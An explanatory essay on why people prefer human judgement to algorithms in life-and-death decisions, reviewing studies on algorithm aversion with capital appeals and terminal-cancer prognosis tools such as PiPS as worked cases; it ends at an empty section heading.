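# Why people prefer human judgement to algorithms in decisions about life and death

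## How the choice between a human and an algorithm is studied

Most people say they want a human to make serious decisions about them. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving a serious risk. In every country, a strong majority chose the human over the algorithm. Psychologists, economists and lawyers call this preference algorithm aversion, and they disagree about how strong it is, when it appears and whether it is a mistake. Here, "algorithm" means any computed procedure that turns facts about a case into a score, prediction or decision, including both a table of points and a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

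A prisoner sentenced to death who believes the verdict is wrong can appeal, asking a higher court to review the decision and correct it. A human judge reads the trial record and the lawyers' arguments, may question the lawyers at a hearing, decides whether any error was serious enough to overturn the verdict, and gives reasons. An algorithm would start from the same record, or from a list of facts taken from it, such as what kind of evidence convicted him, whether a witness has since changed her story, and how often similar convictions have later been overturned. It would then compute the probability that the conviction is unsound. A language model could also draft a complete ruling.

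Another example is a patient with an incurable illness who asks how long she has left. The answer is a prognosis, an estimate of how the illness will progress. A doctor examines her, thinks of similar patients, makes an estimate, and then has to judge how much of it she wants to hear and in what words. An algorithm compares her age, diagnosis and test results with the records of earlier patients and returns a figure, such as a 30 per cent chance of living another six months. If the figure is accurate, about 30 in 100 patients with the same recorded facts will be alive after six months, but it doesn't show whether she will be one of them.

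Anyone who keeps the records can compare a doctor's prognosis and an algorithm's with what happened to the patient, and see which came closer. A ruling on an appeal is harder to check. Whether the trial was fair enough is partly a question of law and values, which no later event settles, and whether the man committed the crime may never be known, especially after an execution. Researchers can therefore measure fairly exactly how well a prognostic algorithm performs, but the performance of an algorithm that ruled on appeals would be disputed.

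### Informing, recommending and deciding

In either case, an algorithm can inform, recommend or decide. In the appeal, it informs if it searches thousands of pages of transcript and points the judge to a contradiction. It recommends if it advises the court to quash the conviction and the judges then vote. It decides if its output is the ruling. For the patient, a prognosis, such as a survival figure on the doctor's screen, only informs, even though the decision may depend heavily on it. Advice to stop chemotherapy is a recommendation, and a system that ended the treatment without asking anyone would be deciding.

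Survey questions often fail to separate advising from deciding, which can make people appear to prefer humans to computers when they don't. Suppose a questionnaire offers a choice between a doctor who advises and a computer that decides. A respondent who picks the doctor may have no objection to computers and only want to make the decision themselves.

*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) separated the choice between a human and an algorithm from the question of who keeps control. In the first of its three experiments, 211 British adults imagined investing part of their income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each either gave advice and left the final decision to the participant, or made the decision and moved the money automatically. Each also offered a return of either 3 or 21 per cent. The researchers varied these features independently,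 so the human was as likely as the algorithm to take control away. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, which was not significantly different from the midpoint. Answers varied widely, which suggests that participants were divided rather than indifferent. Across all three experiments, which involved 841 participants and also covered dating, both control and benefits affected the choice, but their weights differed between investing and dating. Neither setting is comparable to a death sentence, but the experiments show how much an apparent dislike of algorithms can depend on who makes the final decision.

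Broader reviews also suggest that acceptance depends partly on the machine's role. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and report that the public tends to support AI where it seems to add to human capacity, as in medical diagnosis, and to doubt it where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results representing more than 119,000 people and found that the machine's role was one of the features that significantly affected acceptance. So a poll in which patients welcome software that reads scans is poor evidence that they would let software end their treatment. Likewise, someone who rejects a robot judge may welcome a program that helps the defence search the case file.

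### What counts as aversion

Definitions of algorithm aversion differ on whether the algorithm must perform better than the human. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) first define it strictly, as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better at the task. They write that this looks like a serious mistake because it sacrifices accuracy on a question of fact. Under a looser definition, people prefer the human when there is no clear evidence about which performs better, and the preference may or may not be a mistake. They also discuss cases where humans perform better. Some writers call preferring the human in these cases aversion too, though it is hard to see what is wrong with it.

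The strict sense of algorithm aversion is still ambiguous, because an algorithm can be better without the respondent knowing it. A patient who asks for her doctor's prognosis, never having heard that a computed one is more accurate, is guessing which is more accurate rather than rejecting accuracy. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper that compares definitions, finds that researchers disagree about such cases. Some speak of aversion only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option on offer, others as soon as people disapprove of an algorithm that might be superior. Reserving "strict" for cases in which the chooser knows that the algorithm performs better keeps these two uses separate. By that standard, most survey results do not show strict aversion. They record a baseline preference, which is the share of people who choose the human when told nothing about how well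 either performs.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named the opposite tendency in the title of their paper, *Algorithm Appreciation*. They found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Appreciation can be as mistaken as aversion, as when someone defers to a bad risk score because a computer produced it.

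### Four ways of measuring the preference

The simplest method is the forced choice, in which respondents pick either a human or an algorithm. It suits large samples and shows how much information changes people's choices. Kaiser and colleagues gave some respondents a brief description of the human's expertise, which increased the majority for the human by three percentage points. A brief description of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by eleven points, and both descriptions together reduced it by eight. A forced choice doesn't show how much respondents care about the decision or what kind of human they had in mind. One respondent may imagine a wise judge and another an overworked official.

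Baseline preferences also vary widely between surveys. Reisch and Sunstein, in *In Praise of Computation*, found people about evenly divided, while the six-country survey found a strong majority for the human. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law-review article, reports that consumers preferred the algorithm in a range of representative scenarios. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes the surveys behind that article, in which about 4,000 people each considered one decision, about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a sizable fine. Respondents wanted a person involved as the stakes rose. They also tended to stay with whichever option the survey had given them at the start, so a single percentage is weak evidence of a fixed preference.

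In a vignette experiment, people read a short invented case and rate how fair or acceptable the decision is, without directly comparing a human with an algorithm. The researcher varies one detail at random, here whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Because nothing else differs, a gap between the two groups' ratings must come from that detail. These experiments provide the field's clearest evidence of cause, but their measures of fairness are weak. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, eleven of them on criminal justice. Seven relied on a single question such as "How fair was this?", sixteen adapted scales that psychologists had written for human decisions, and none used a validated scale made for algorithms that covered several dimensions of fairness.

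A single fairness score can also hide differences between humans and algorithms. In one experiment covered by the review, with German and American participants, algorithms scored higher on consistency and humans on personableness. Both qualities count towards a fair procedure, so averaging them might show no difference. The fourteen studies in the review that compared humans with algorithms directly gave mixed results, and some of that variation may arise because participants were asked about different things under the word "fair".

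A third method ignores opinions and looks at the use people make of advice. The participant gives an estimate, sees someone else's, and may revise. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues measured the weight people give an algorithm's advice by how far they move their own estimate towards it. A doctor who first guesses that a patient has twelve months to live, sees an algorithm's estimate of six and settles on nine has given the algorithm a weight of one half. A weight of zero would mean that she ignored it, and one that she adopted it outright. The preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters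 also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate. The method covers only algorithms that inform or recommend. The person always makes the final decision, so a high weight doesn't show that they would let the algorithm decide.

Even on the same task, the kind of adviser people choose may not be the one whose advice they use most. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that the kind of adviser people said they preferred did not predict whether or how they used the advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected that two bodies of forecasting research reached opposite results because one asked people which forecast they preferred and the other measured how far they took advice.

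In the fourth method, the choice has real consequences for participants. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment in which participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money among them. More than 60 per cent chose the algorithm, and worries about human bias did not explain the choice. However, Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports that participants were generally happier with the decisions that people had made. Someone's choice of decider therefore does not show how they will feel about the decision, which matters for patients and prisoners because they have to live with the result.

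Behaviour can be hard to interpret even when the stakes are real. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study of ride-hailing drivers who often ignored an algorithm's advice about where to wait for passengers. The algorithm served the efficiency of the whole system and not each driver's income, so ignoring it was not necessarily a sign of aversion, and some of the drivers may have been right. Researchers can also ethically create only small stakes, so they cannot run the redistribution experiment with executions.

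### From survey respondents to patients and prisoners

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds an aversion to AI that is small by the usual convention, averaging −0.21 standard deviations. The aversion seems to weaken in more realistic studies, and for judgements of competence and performance it comes close to zero in the most recent years. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) pools 163 studies and finds that appreciation is stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Both findings are reasons to doubt that people's opinions of AI, favourable or unfavourable, predict their behaviour. They are weaker reasons to think that aversion disappears in a courtroom or a hospice, because the first analysis concerns consumers and found more negative responses in areas such as public safety.

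Nearly 60 per cent of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and most people who answer surveys of the general public are healthy and not in prison. A respondent who says that a human should hear a condemned prisoner's appeal is answering as a citizen about the kind of court she wants, while the prisoner is concerned with whether a human or an algorithm is more likely to save his life. Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged an algorithm fairer when its decision favoured them. If a modest advantage can shift a judgement of fairness, the prisoner's much larger stake could shift his further, but nobody knows in advance whether it would favour the human or the algorithm.

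A human court has already convicted him, so he also has experience of human judgement that she may lack. Another experiment in the same review, on policing in the United States, found that Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that their own group lacked representation among the human decision-makers. The dying patient's position differs from the healthy respondent's in another way, because the healthy respondent can imagine wanting an exact figure or a kind doctor without having to hear either.

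Courts and hospitals depend on public consent, and surveying the public is still a reasonable way to learn what people will tolerate. But it is much less useful for learning what prisoners or patients want.

The percentage of people who prefer a human doesn't show why they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) complained that earlier writers had offered plausible reasons for algorithm aversion without evidence of which ones caused it. When lives are at stake, there are three competing explanations. The first is that people wrongly believe the human is more accurate, in which case good evidence of the algorithm's record should weaken the preference. Sunstein and Gaffe list ignorance of why algorithms perform well among the causes of aversion. The second is that a person whose life is in question is owed another person's attention, as a matter of respect that no gain in accuracy can replace.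 The third is that people want reasons and a chance to be heard, which are part of what psychologists call procedural justice, and would accept a machine that gave them both.

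## What people choose when a court decides

A court that hears an appeal against a death sentence normally reviews the trial rather than repeating it. In the United States, which has executed more than 1,500 people since it reinstated the death penalty in 1976, the judges in the first appeal work from the written record of the trial and hear no witnesses. They look for legal errors, such as evidence that the jury should not have seen or a wrong instruction about the law. They can still uphold the verdict if they are satisfied that an error made no difference. On the facts, they ask only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence it heard. A jury that believes a lying witness has made no legal error, so an innocent person can lose the first appeal even if the judges make no mistakes.

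At later stages, courts can consider material from outside the record. The prisoner may try to show that the prosecution hid evidence, that his own lawyer was incompetent, or that a new DNA test points to someone else. Time limits and rules requiring deference to earlier courts make this hard. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that new evidence of innocence does not normally entitle a prisoner to relief in the federal courts if his trial was otherwise constitutional. The court left room for an exception where the evidence was truly persuasive, and pointed to clemency as the traditional remedy.

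Clemency is a decision by a governor, a president or a board to pardon a prisoner or reduce the sentence. It can be granted even if the court made no error. Remorse, mental illness, an abusive childhood or lingering doubt about the verdict can all be grounds for it, and whoever decides seldom has to give reasons.

Even with these limits, the most common outcome of an American death sentence is that a court later sets it aside. Often the prisoner has not been found innocent and gets a life sentence instead. The result also depends on which judges hear the case. Federal appeals usually go to panels of three judges, and panels with mostly Democratic appointees set death sentences aside more often than those with mostly Republican appointees.

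An algorithm that is good at finding contradictions in testimony could still be useless at judging whether those contradictions should have changed the verdict, or at deciding whether to spare a guilty man.

### Who should hear the appeal

There appears to be no published study of whether people think a human or a machine should hear the appeal of someone wrongly sentenced to death. The six-country survey by Kaiser and colleagues has the most similar stakes, but the majority they report as preferring a human is for the survey overall, not for capital appeals.

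If someone did ask, a majority would probably choose the human, though this isn't certain, because Reisch and Sunstein found an even split with a similar forced choice. The result would depend heavily on the wording. Respondents who read "wrongly sentenced" learn that the prisoner is innocent and that humans have already got his case wrong, neither of which an appeal court knows at the outset. They might then reasonably want whichever reviewer is more likely to discover the mistake. Without the word "wrongly", they also have to consider the risk of freeing a murderer. A good experiment would vary whether respondents were told that the prisoner was innocent, that he was guilty or nothing either way. It would separately vary whether the algorithm informed the decision, recommended one or made it.

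Research on whether people favour human judges over automated ones has had mixed results. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) describes several earlier experiments, none of which involved an appeal. Chen and colleagues found that people rated a human judge's procedure as fairer than a robot's. In a study by Yalcin and colleagues, participants who imagined divorcing a partner trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one and were more willing to bring the case before a human. Hayashi and colleagues asked participants to act as jurors in a case about a robbery and killing. The participants took account of sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, but deferred more to the humans when they wanted a heavier sentence. In another experiment, however, 958 Dutch respondents rated automated decisions as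 more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters.

### What people expect a computer judge to do

People might want a human judge because they expect a different verdict from a human than from a computer. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, ran six experiments in which 2,664 US residents predicted what a human judge and an autonomous computer would do with the same limited evidence. In the first four, a bus company was on trial because a bus had killed a woman's dog. The evidence was either testimony that the bus was blue or the fact that the Blue Bus Company ran most of the buses in the area. The strength of the evidence ranged from 80 to 98 per cent.

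In all four experiments, participants thought a computer was more likely than a human judge to find the company guilty. In one of them, the average prediction on a seven-point scale was 5.30 for the computer and 4.61 for the human judge. Participants who imagined deciding the case themselves averaged 4.36, not significantly different from the prediction for the human judge. So participants expected a human judge to decide roughly as they would, and a computer to be harsher.

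The fifth experiment tested whether people expect computers to punish more readily than humans, or to act more readily on evidence in general. A taxi had either run a woman over or rushed an injured woman to hospital, and the judge could punish or reward the company that probably owned it. Participants expected the computer to be readier than the human to do either, but the gap was larger for punishment (0.88 points) than for reward (0.50). English and colleagues suggest that people may expect a computer to act more readily because they think it cannot feel doubt. They also caution that participants may have seen a hit-and-run as a more extreme event than a lift to hospital. In the last experiment, it made no difference whether the taxi had injured a woman or killed her dog, so there was no sign that the expectation grows with the stakes. However, the range of stakes was narrow, and nobody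 in these stories faced prison.

People who believe that computers convict on weak evidence have a sensible reason to keep them out of criminal trials, but the same belief may not justify keeping them out of appeals. An appellant wants the court to act on evidence that his conviction is unsound, and a computer that acts readily on uncertain evidence might overturn more convictions too. The results for rewards hint at this, but English and colleagues did not test it, and they measured predictions rather than preferences. The belief may also be false, because whoever builds a computer judge chooses how much evidence it needs and could set that threshold higher than any human judge would.

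Participants in the last two experiments also expected a human judge to give more weight to a witness than to statistics of similar strength. Those who read plain text without cartoon pictures of the judges expected the computer to treat the two kinds of evidence alike. This could matter to a wrongly convicted prisoner, because some of the evidence in his favour may be statistical. For example, the only witness against him might be a cellmate who claimed to have heard him confess, and courts may have overturned an unusually high share of such convictions. A human judge might say that this share proves nothing about his case. A computer of the kind participants imagined would count it, but would count statistics against him just as readily.

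*Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* (Schenk, 2025) reports a survey experiment on which qualities make an AI judge more acceptable. Schenk gave 793 Swiss university students short descriptions of an AI that decides, with no human involved, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and in whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students rated all four combinations, which produced 3,007 judgements.

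On a five-point scale, consistency raised the acceptability of the AI by 0.26 points and empathy raised it by 0.45. Students with a stronger social orientation, meaning they cared more about their connections with other people and about helping society, were less willing to accept the AI overall, but empathy made more difference to them. Empathy added about 0.44 points for a student of average social orientation and about 0.70 for one who scored a point higher on social orientation.

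Schenk did not include a human judge, so his results can't show whether an AI with both qualities would have been as acceptable as a person. The students were also rating a hypothetical machine, since he notes wide agreement that no AI yet has feelings. An earlier experiment by Watamura and other colleagues comes closer to a comparison. Participants watched clips of a trial, and they trusted a robot judge that simulated empathy for the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge, and accepted its sentence as readily.

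### Experiments in which the human judge had no advantage

Watamura and colleagues expected jurors to side with the human judge when a case called for compassion, and tested this in two experiments in Japan. Japan still has the death penalty, and its lay judges decide verdicts and sentences with professional judges. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her sleeping husband, either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented being pressed to leave the house. Participants read that an experienced judge and an AI trained on case law had received the same information, but one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

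The circumstances of the killing had a large effect. In the first experiment, the average was 3.43 for the beaten wife and 5.20 for the other. In the second, it was 3.64 for the son whose mother wanted to die and 5.98 for the resentful one. Whether the judge or the AI was the one recommending prison made no significant difference, even in the cases that called for compassion.

This is good evidence against a strong pull towards the human judge, but it doesn't show that participants trusted the AI. Suppose the judge's recommendation moves a juror by some amount in its direction, and the AI's recommendation moves her by another amount in the opposite direction. Comparing the two groups then gives:

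average when the judge recommends prison − average when the AI does = 2 × (pull of the judge − pull of the AI)

The result is zero whether jurors give both recommendations equal weight or ignore both. The experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities because the judge and the AI disagreed in every version and no group decided without advice. Watamura and colleagues suggest that the moral weight of the circumstances may have mattered more to participants than who recommended what.

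They also excluded about half the participants for wrong answers to questions about the story, 948 of 1,735 in the first experiment and 871 of 1,731 in the second. The remaining samples of 787 and 860 were large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, but the people in them may be unusually careful readers. Watamura and colleagues also suggest that other researchers may have found no aversion and never published the result, in which case the published studies would overstate the public's aversion to AI judges.

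Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, also found little sign of aversion. They told 209 people about a punishment and varied only whether a judge or an AI had imposed it. The punishment was either two hours of community service for someone who refused to clean up after a dog, or a year in prison for someone whose fire had destroyed ten hectares of forest. Participants thought the community service more likely to deter others when the AI imposed it, but there was no significant difference for the prison sentence. They rated the community service about equally fair whoever imposed it. The sample was small and consisted of students' friends, relatives and classmates, so this is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that people may object less to a particular sentence from an AI than to the idea of an AI judge.

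In all of these experiments, people judged someone else's case, but economists have also tested what people choose when they face punishment themselves. In their game, four members of a group of five received 200 points each and decided how much to contribute to a common project. Anyone who contributed less than the full amount broke the rule and had to lose points. The rule-breaker chose whether a computer or the fifth member, who acted as an outside observer, would impose the penalty. In one version, both had to follow the same table of penalties. In another, the computer picked a milder or a harsher penalty at random with equal odds, while the observer was free to choose between them. A player who had contributed 100 points would lose either 95 or 150, a difference worth about two euros. In a third version, players didn't know how many points the computer or the observer would take.

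Players who had committed large violations preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. In the version with two penalties, a player who cared only about money should have picked the observer if he thought the observer would choose the milder penalty more than half the time. The players who had cheated most may have doubted that, or disliked having a person judge them. The stakes were trivial compared with a prison sentence, but the game gives the clearest evidence that wrongdoers do not always prefer a human judge.

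### The innocent appellant

An innocent prisoner seems to have the most to gain from accuracy, but he may still have reason to insist on a human when an algorithm has the better overall score, because a single figure for accuracy can mislead him badly. Most people who appeal are probably guilty, so a reviewer can be right most of the time by rejecting nearly everyone. Suppose that 1,000 prisoners appeal and 40 of them are innocent. The numbers in this table are invented, and a decision is treated as correct only if it matches the prisoner's guilt or innocence. A real court may also have to overturn a guilty person's conviction because the trial was unfair.

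| Reviewer | Innocent prisoners who win | Guilty prisoners who win | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 20 of 40 | 100 of 960 | 880 of 1,000 |
| Algorithm | 12 of 40 | 20 of 960 | 952 of 1,000 |
| Rejecting every appeal | 0 of 40 | 0 of 960 | 960 of 1,000 |

The only figure that matters to an innocent prisoner is the share of innocent appellants who win. In this example, the algorithm is more accurate than the judges overall, but it gives him a 30 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. Rejecting every appeal would be the most accurate policy, but he would be executed. If he knew instead that the algorithm did better for innocent appellants, choosing the judges would be a mistake unless he had a special reason to think his case was an exception. Sunstein and Gaffe allow for such reasons. For instance, he might have a witness who is persuasive in person but whose evidence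 looks weak in a transcript.

Nobody can measure that share well, for humans or for algorithms, because researchers know only about the wrongful convictions that somebody discovered. An algorithm trained on past appeals would have the same gap, because an innocent man whose appeals all failed would appear in its data as guilty. It would learn to recognise the kinds of mistake that courts already catch. Human judgement has failed the prisoner, as it has failed every wrongly convicted person, but that doesn't show that an algorithm would make fewer mistakes.

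He may also have a reason to prefer reviewers who disagree with one another. If three courts each have an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting the error, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. An algorithm with a 50 per cent chance would do better than any single court, but running it three times on the same record would give the same answer each time. The consistency that the Swiss students valued does not help a man whose case the algorithm gets wrong. This example overstates the courts' advantage, because real courts are far from independent and later ones defer to earlier ones. New evidence could also change the algorithm's answer, just as it could change a court's.

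An innocent prisoner would do best if the algorithm reviewed his case in addition to the judges instead of replacing them. If either could overturn his conviction, his chance of winning would be at least as good as with the better of the two alone. But more of the guilty would also win, which is presumably why a state might refuse this arrangement.

### The guilty appellant

A guilty prisoner has much the same reason as an innocent one to want an algorithm to help check his trial for legal errors, even though a more accurate judgement of his guilt wouldn't help him. If the trial contained a serious legal error, he is entitled to have a court find it, and an algorithm that checked every page of the record might do this better than a tired judge. A judge who is sure the prisoner is guilty may also be tempted to call the error harmless.

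A defendant who faces a death sentence and has no legal argument has to hope for mercy, so it seems natural for him to prefer a human. The people English and colleagues surveyed would probably have expected a computer to be harsher. The US Supreme Court has rejected mandatory death sentences since 1976, so the law requires someone to consider the individual before imposing one. A person who hears about the defendant's childhood may decide to spare him, whereas an algorithm can give it weight only if its designers have allowed that.

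Humans can also be harsher than he hopes. The Death Penalty Information Center (2014), in *studies the effects of judge vs jury sentencing*, summarises research by Hans and colleagues, who found that replacing juries with judges made death sentences more likely. The research compared judges with juries, not humans with machines, but it shows that a prisoner can't count on mercy from a human without knowing which human will decide. Empathy can also work against him, because a judge who can imagine his suffering can also imagine the victim's, and is likely to feel it more strongly the worse the crime. The worst cheats in the punishment game may have expected something similar.

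A prisoner facing execution has reason to prefer a human if he thinks a human is more likely than the algorithm to spare him. Whether that is true depends on his crime, the judges or governor he faces, and the algorithm's design. A state could build an algorithm that commuted a fifth of all death sentences at random, and a prisoner whose governor never grants clemency would be foolish to turn it down.

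In the punishment game, players generally rated penalties from a computer and a human observer as equally fair. But they thought the milder penalty was fairer when the observer had chosen it than when the computer had picked it at random. They seem to have valued the decision to be lenient as well as the points they kept.

Letting each prisoner choose between the judges and the algorithm would not overcome the difference between them. If innocent prisoners tended to choose the algorithm and guilty ones the judges, the judges would soon treat that choice as a sign of guilt. Guilty prisoners would then have a reason to choose the algorithm too, and an innocent man with a good reason to want a human hearing would look guilty for asking for one.

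## What dying patients want from a prognosis

A prognosis, unlike a ruling on an appeal, eventually turns out right or wrong. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to one of five hospice programmes in Chicago, asked how long each patient would live, and later compared the answers with the dates of death. Of 468 estimates from 343 doctors, 20 per cent were accurate, 63 per cent were too optimistic and 17 per cent were too pessimistic. A prediction of 30 days counted as accurate if the patient died between about day 20 and day 40. Even when the range was widened to between half and twice the actual survival, only 34 per cent of the estimates were accurate.

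The doctors in the Chicago study overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3 on average, but the typical error was probably smaller. The figure is an average of ratios, so a patient who died two days after her doctor predicted two months adds a ratio of 30 and pulls the average up. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) lists the study's median prediction as 77 days and its median survival as 24, which suggests that a typical patient's survival was overestimated about threefold. Across the 17 studies the review compared in this way, the median prediction ranged from 86 days below the median survival to 93 days above it, with thirteen overestimates and five underestimates.

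In Chicago, the most experienced doctors made fewer errors, but doctors who had known the patient longer made more. Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, blamed attachment. She described a woman with advanced breast cancer and a stomach bleed that Smith had expected to be reversible. Smith didn't raise the question of resuscitation because she didn't want to scare her, and that night the woman went into shock and needed a breathing tube. But attachment can't be the whole explanation, because Christakis and Lamont report that each extra year of the relationship raised the odds of an overly pessimistic estimate, as opposed to a correct one, by 12 per cent. Whatever the reason, a patient who trusts her doctor's estimate because they have known each other for years may be relying on him for something a stranger would do better.

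Doctors seem to do better when the question allows for uncertainty. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, how long 90, 50 and 10 per cent of similar patients would live. About 10 per cent of the patients died before the time that 90 per cent were expected to survive, as should happen if the estimates are sound. These patients lived for a median of 12 months, so they were at an earlier stage than those in Chicago, which may explain some of the difference. But a doctor who has to name a single date must also guess whether this patient will do better or worse than others like her, and there may be no way to know.

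### How a computed prognosis works

An algorithm avoids that guess by giving a probability. The PiPS models, which British researchers built for patients with advanced cancer, estimate the chance that a patient will live 14 days and the chance that she will live 56 days. A doctor or nurse enters facts such as her pulse, how active she still is, her score on a short test of memory and awareness, and whether she has lost her appetite. The version called PiPS-B also needs blood results, including the white cell count. PiPS-A does without them. Each model multiplies the facts by fixed weights and adds them up to a score, which it converts into a probability:

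probability of surviving the period = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, and a score of −0.85 gives about 30 per cent.

One of the facts PiPS-B uses is a clinician's rating of the patient's general health, from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). So it relies partly on the kind of clinical impression that people usually contrast with an algorithm, although it gives that impression the same weight for every patient.

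In the full report on the models' largest British test, Stone et al. (2021) describe how the two probabilities become a single answer. The answer is "days" if the patient's chance of living 14 days is 50 per cent or less, "weeks" if the chance is above 50 per cent for 14 days but not for 56, and "months" if it is above 50 per cent for both. A patient with a 49 per cent chance of living 56 days therefore gets a different answer from one with a 51 per cent chance, even though their prospects are almost the same.

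*The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)*, a shorter paper by Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues (2021), reports the results of the test. It followed 1,833 patients with incurable cancer at 27 palliative care services, half of whom died within about 45 days. A doctor and a nurse separately predicted whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months, and discussed the case if they disagreed. Most of these clinicians were experienced palliative care specialists. Among the 1,484 patients with complete data for PiPS-B, the clinicians' joint prediction was right for 914 and the algorithm's for 910, or about 61 per cent each. PiPS-A was less accurate than the clinicians, at 56 per cent against 62.

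Picking one of three broad periods is much easier than coming within a third of the right number of days, so these clinicians were not necessarily three times as good as the doctors in Chicago. A clinician who answered "months" for every patient would have been right for 49 per cent of the 1,484.

The clinicians and PiPS-B were almost equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes.

| How long the patient lived | Doctor and nurse correct | PiPS-B correct |
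|---|---|---|
| Less than 14 days | 154 of 405 (38%) | 75 of 254 (30%) |
| 14 to 55 days | 321 of 601 (53%) | 340 of 510 (67%) |
| 56 days or more | 659 of 825 (80%) | 495 of 720 (69%) |

The clinicians' column includes 347 more patients than the column for the algorithm, PiPS-B, and a larger share of them died within days, so the comparison is only rough. Still, 72 per cent of the clinicians' errors were too optimistic, compared with 56 per cent of the algorithm's, so a patient who most fears false hope has some reason to prefer PiPS-B. But when the clinicians said "days", they were right 82 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for PiPS-B, so they are probably the better guide for a son deciding whether to fly home tonight.

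A patient who prefers an experienced palliative team's estimate to that of PiPS-B is therefore not algorithm-averse in the strict sense, because the algorithm is no more accurate. Stone and colleagues suggest that it might be more accurate than a junior doctor or a GP working alone, but they didn't test this. *A systematically structured review of biomarkers of dying in cancer patients* summarises an earlier Korean study of 202 patients, in which PiPS-B was right for 49.5 per cent and the clinicians for 46.5 per cent, a difference of about six patients.

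PiPS-B is a fairly simple statistical model. Researchers have since tried machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large sets of patient records. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review from August 2026, predicting death and survival is still the most studied use of machine learning in the field. Some models predict death within 30 days of a hospital stay, others within 12 or 15 months among people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for those over 65. Researchers have also tried to estimate survival from movement sensors that patients wear.

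Hospitals may adopt such a model before anyone has independently checked it. Several US medical centres use the Epic End of Life Care Index, which comes with a widely used medical records system and predicts whether a patient will die within a year. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested it on patients with metastatic cancer and knew of no earlier independent validation. A patient whose doctor quotes a figure from such an index can't assume that the index has a record like PiPS-B's.

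### What patients said about a computed estimate

As part of PiPS2, a researcher interviewed 29 patients, 20 carers and 32 clinicians. Most of the patients and carers wanted detailed information about how long the patient had left, mainly so that they could put their finances in order and plan a funeral. They often complained that doctors were vague or too hopeful. A man of 63 in a hospice wanted to know whether he had a couple of weeks, a couple of months or until the end of the year, but said "nobody dare tell me". But a woman of 92 said she had lived a long life, and thought that knowing exactly when she would die would only make her more anxious.

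Every patient and carer found PiPS acceptable for clinical use. They thought it could help doctors estimate survival and bring up the subject. A 61-year-old woman had noticed that doctors treated the time left as a big secret, and thought having a result to point to would make it easier for them to start talking.

The clearest preference for human judgement came from a GP who would "always trust my own clinical judgement". Another GP doubted that it was ethical to take blood from people with advanced cancer just to get an estimate, especially at home. But many clinicians were interested in PiPS. They said it could give them more confidence even if it was no more accurate than they were. A palliative care consultant wanted to use it as evidence when other doctors refused to believe a patient was close to death.

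These interviews neither support nor refute the claim that terminally ill patients prefer a doctor's word to an algorithm's, because the study doesn't report patients choosing between the two. The patients approved of a tool that a doctor would use and explain to them, but they may still have wanted the doctor to have the final say.

The interviews may have been too favourable to PiPS. Few of the people interviewed had declined to take part in the main study, and those who declined may have liked the idea less. The same researcher recruited and interviewed the patients, which Stone and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged positive answers. Of the 29 patients, 25 came from two hospices in one city, where they were presumably used to staff talking about death.

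### Whether sicker people are more wary of AI

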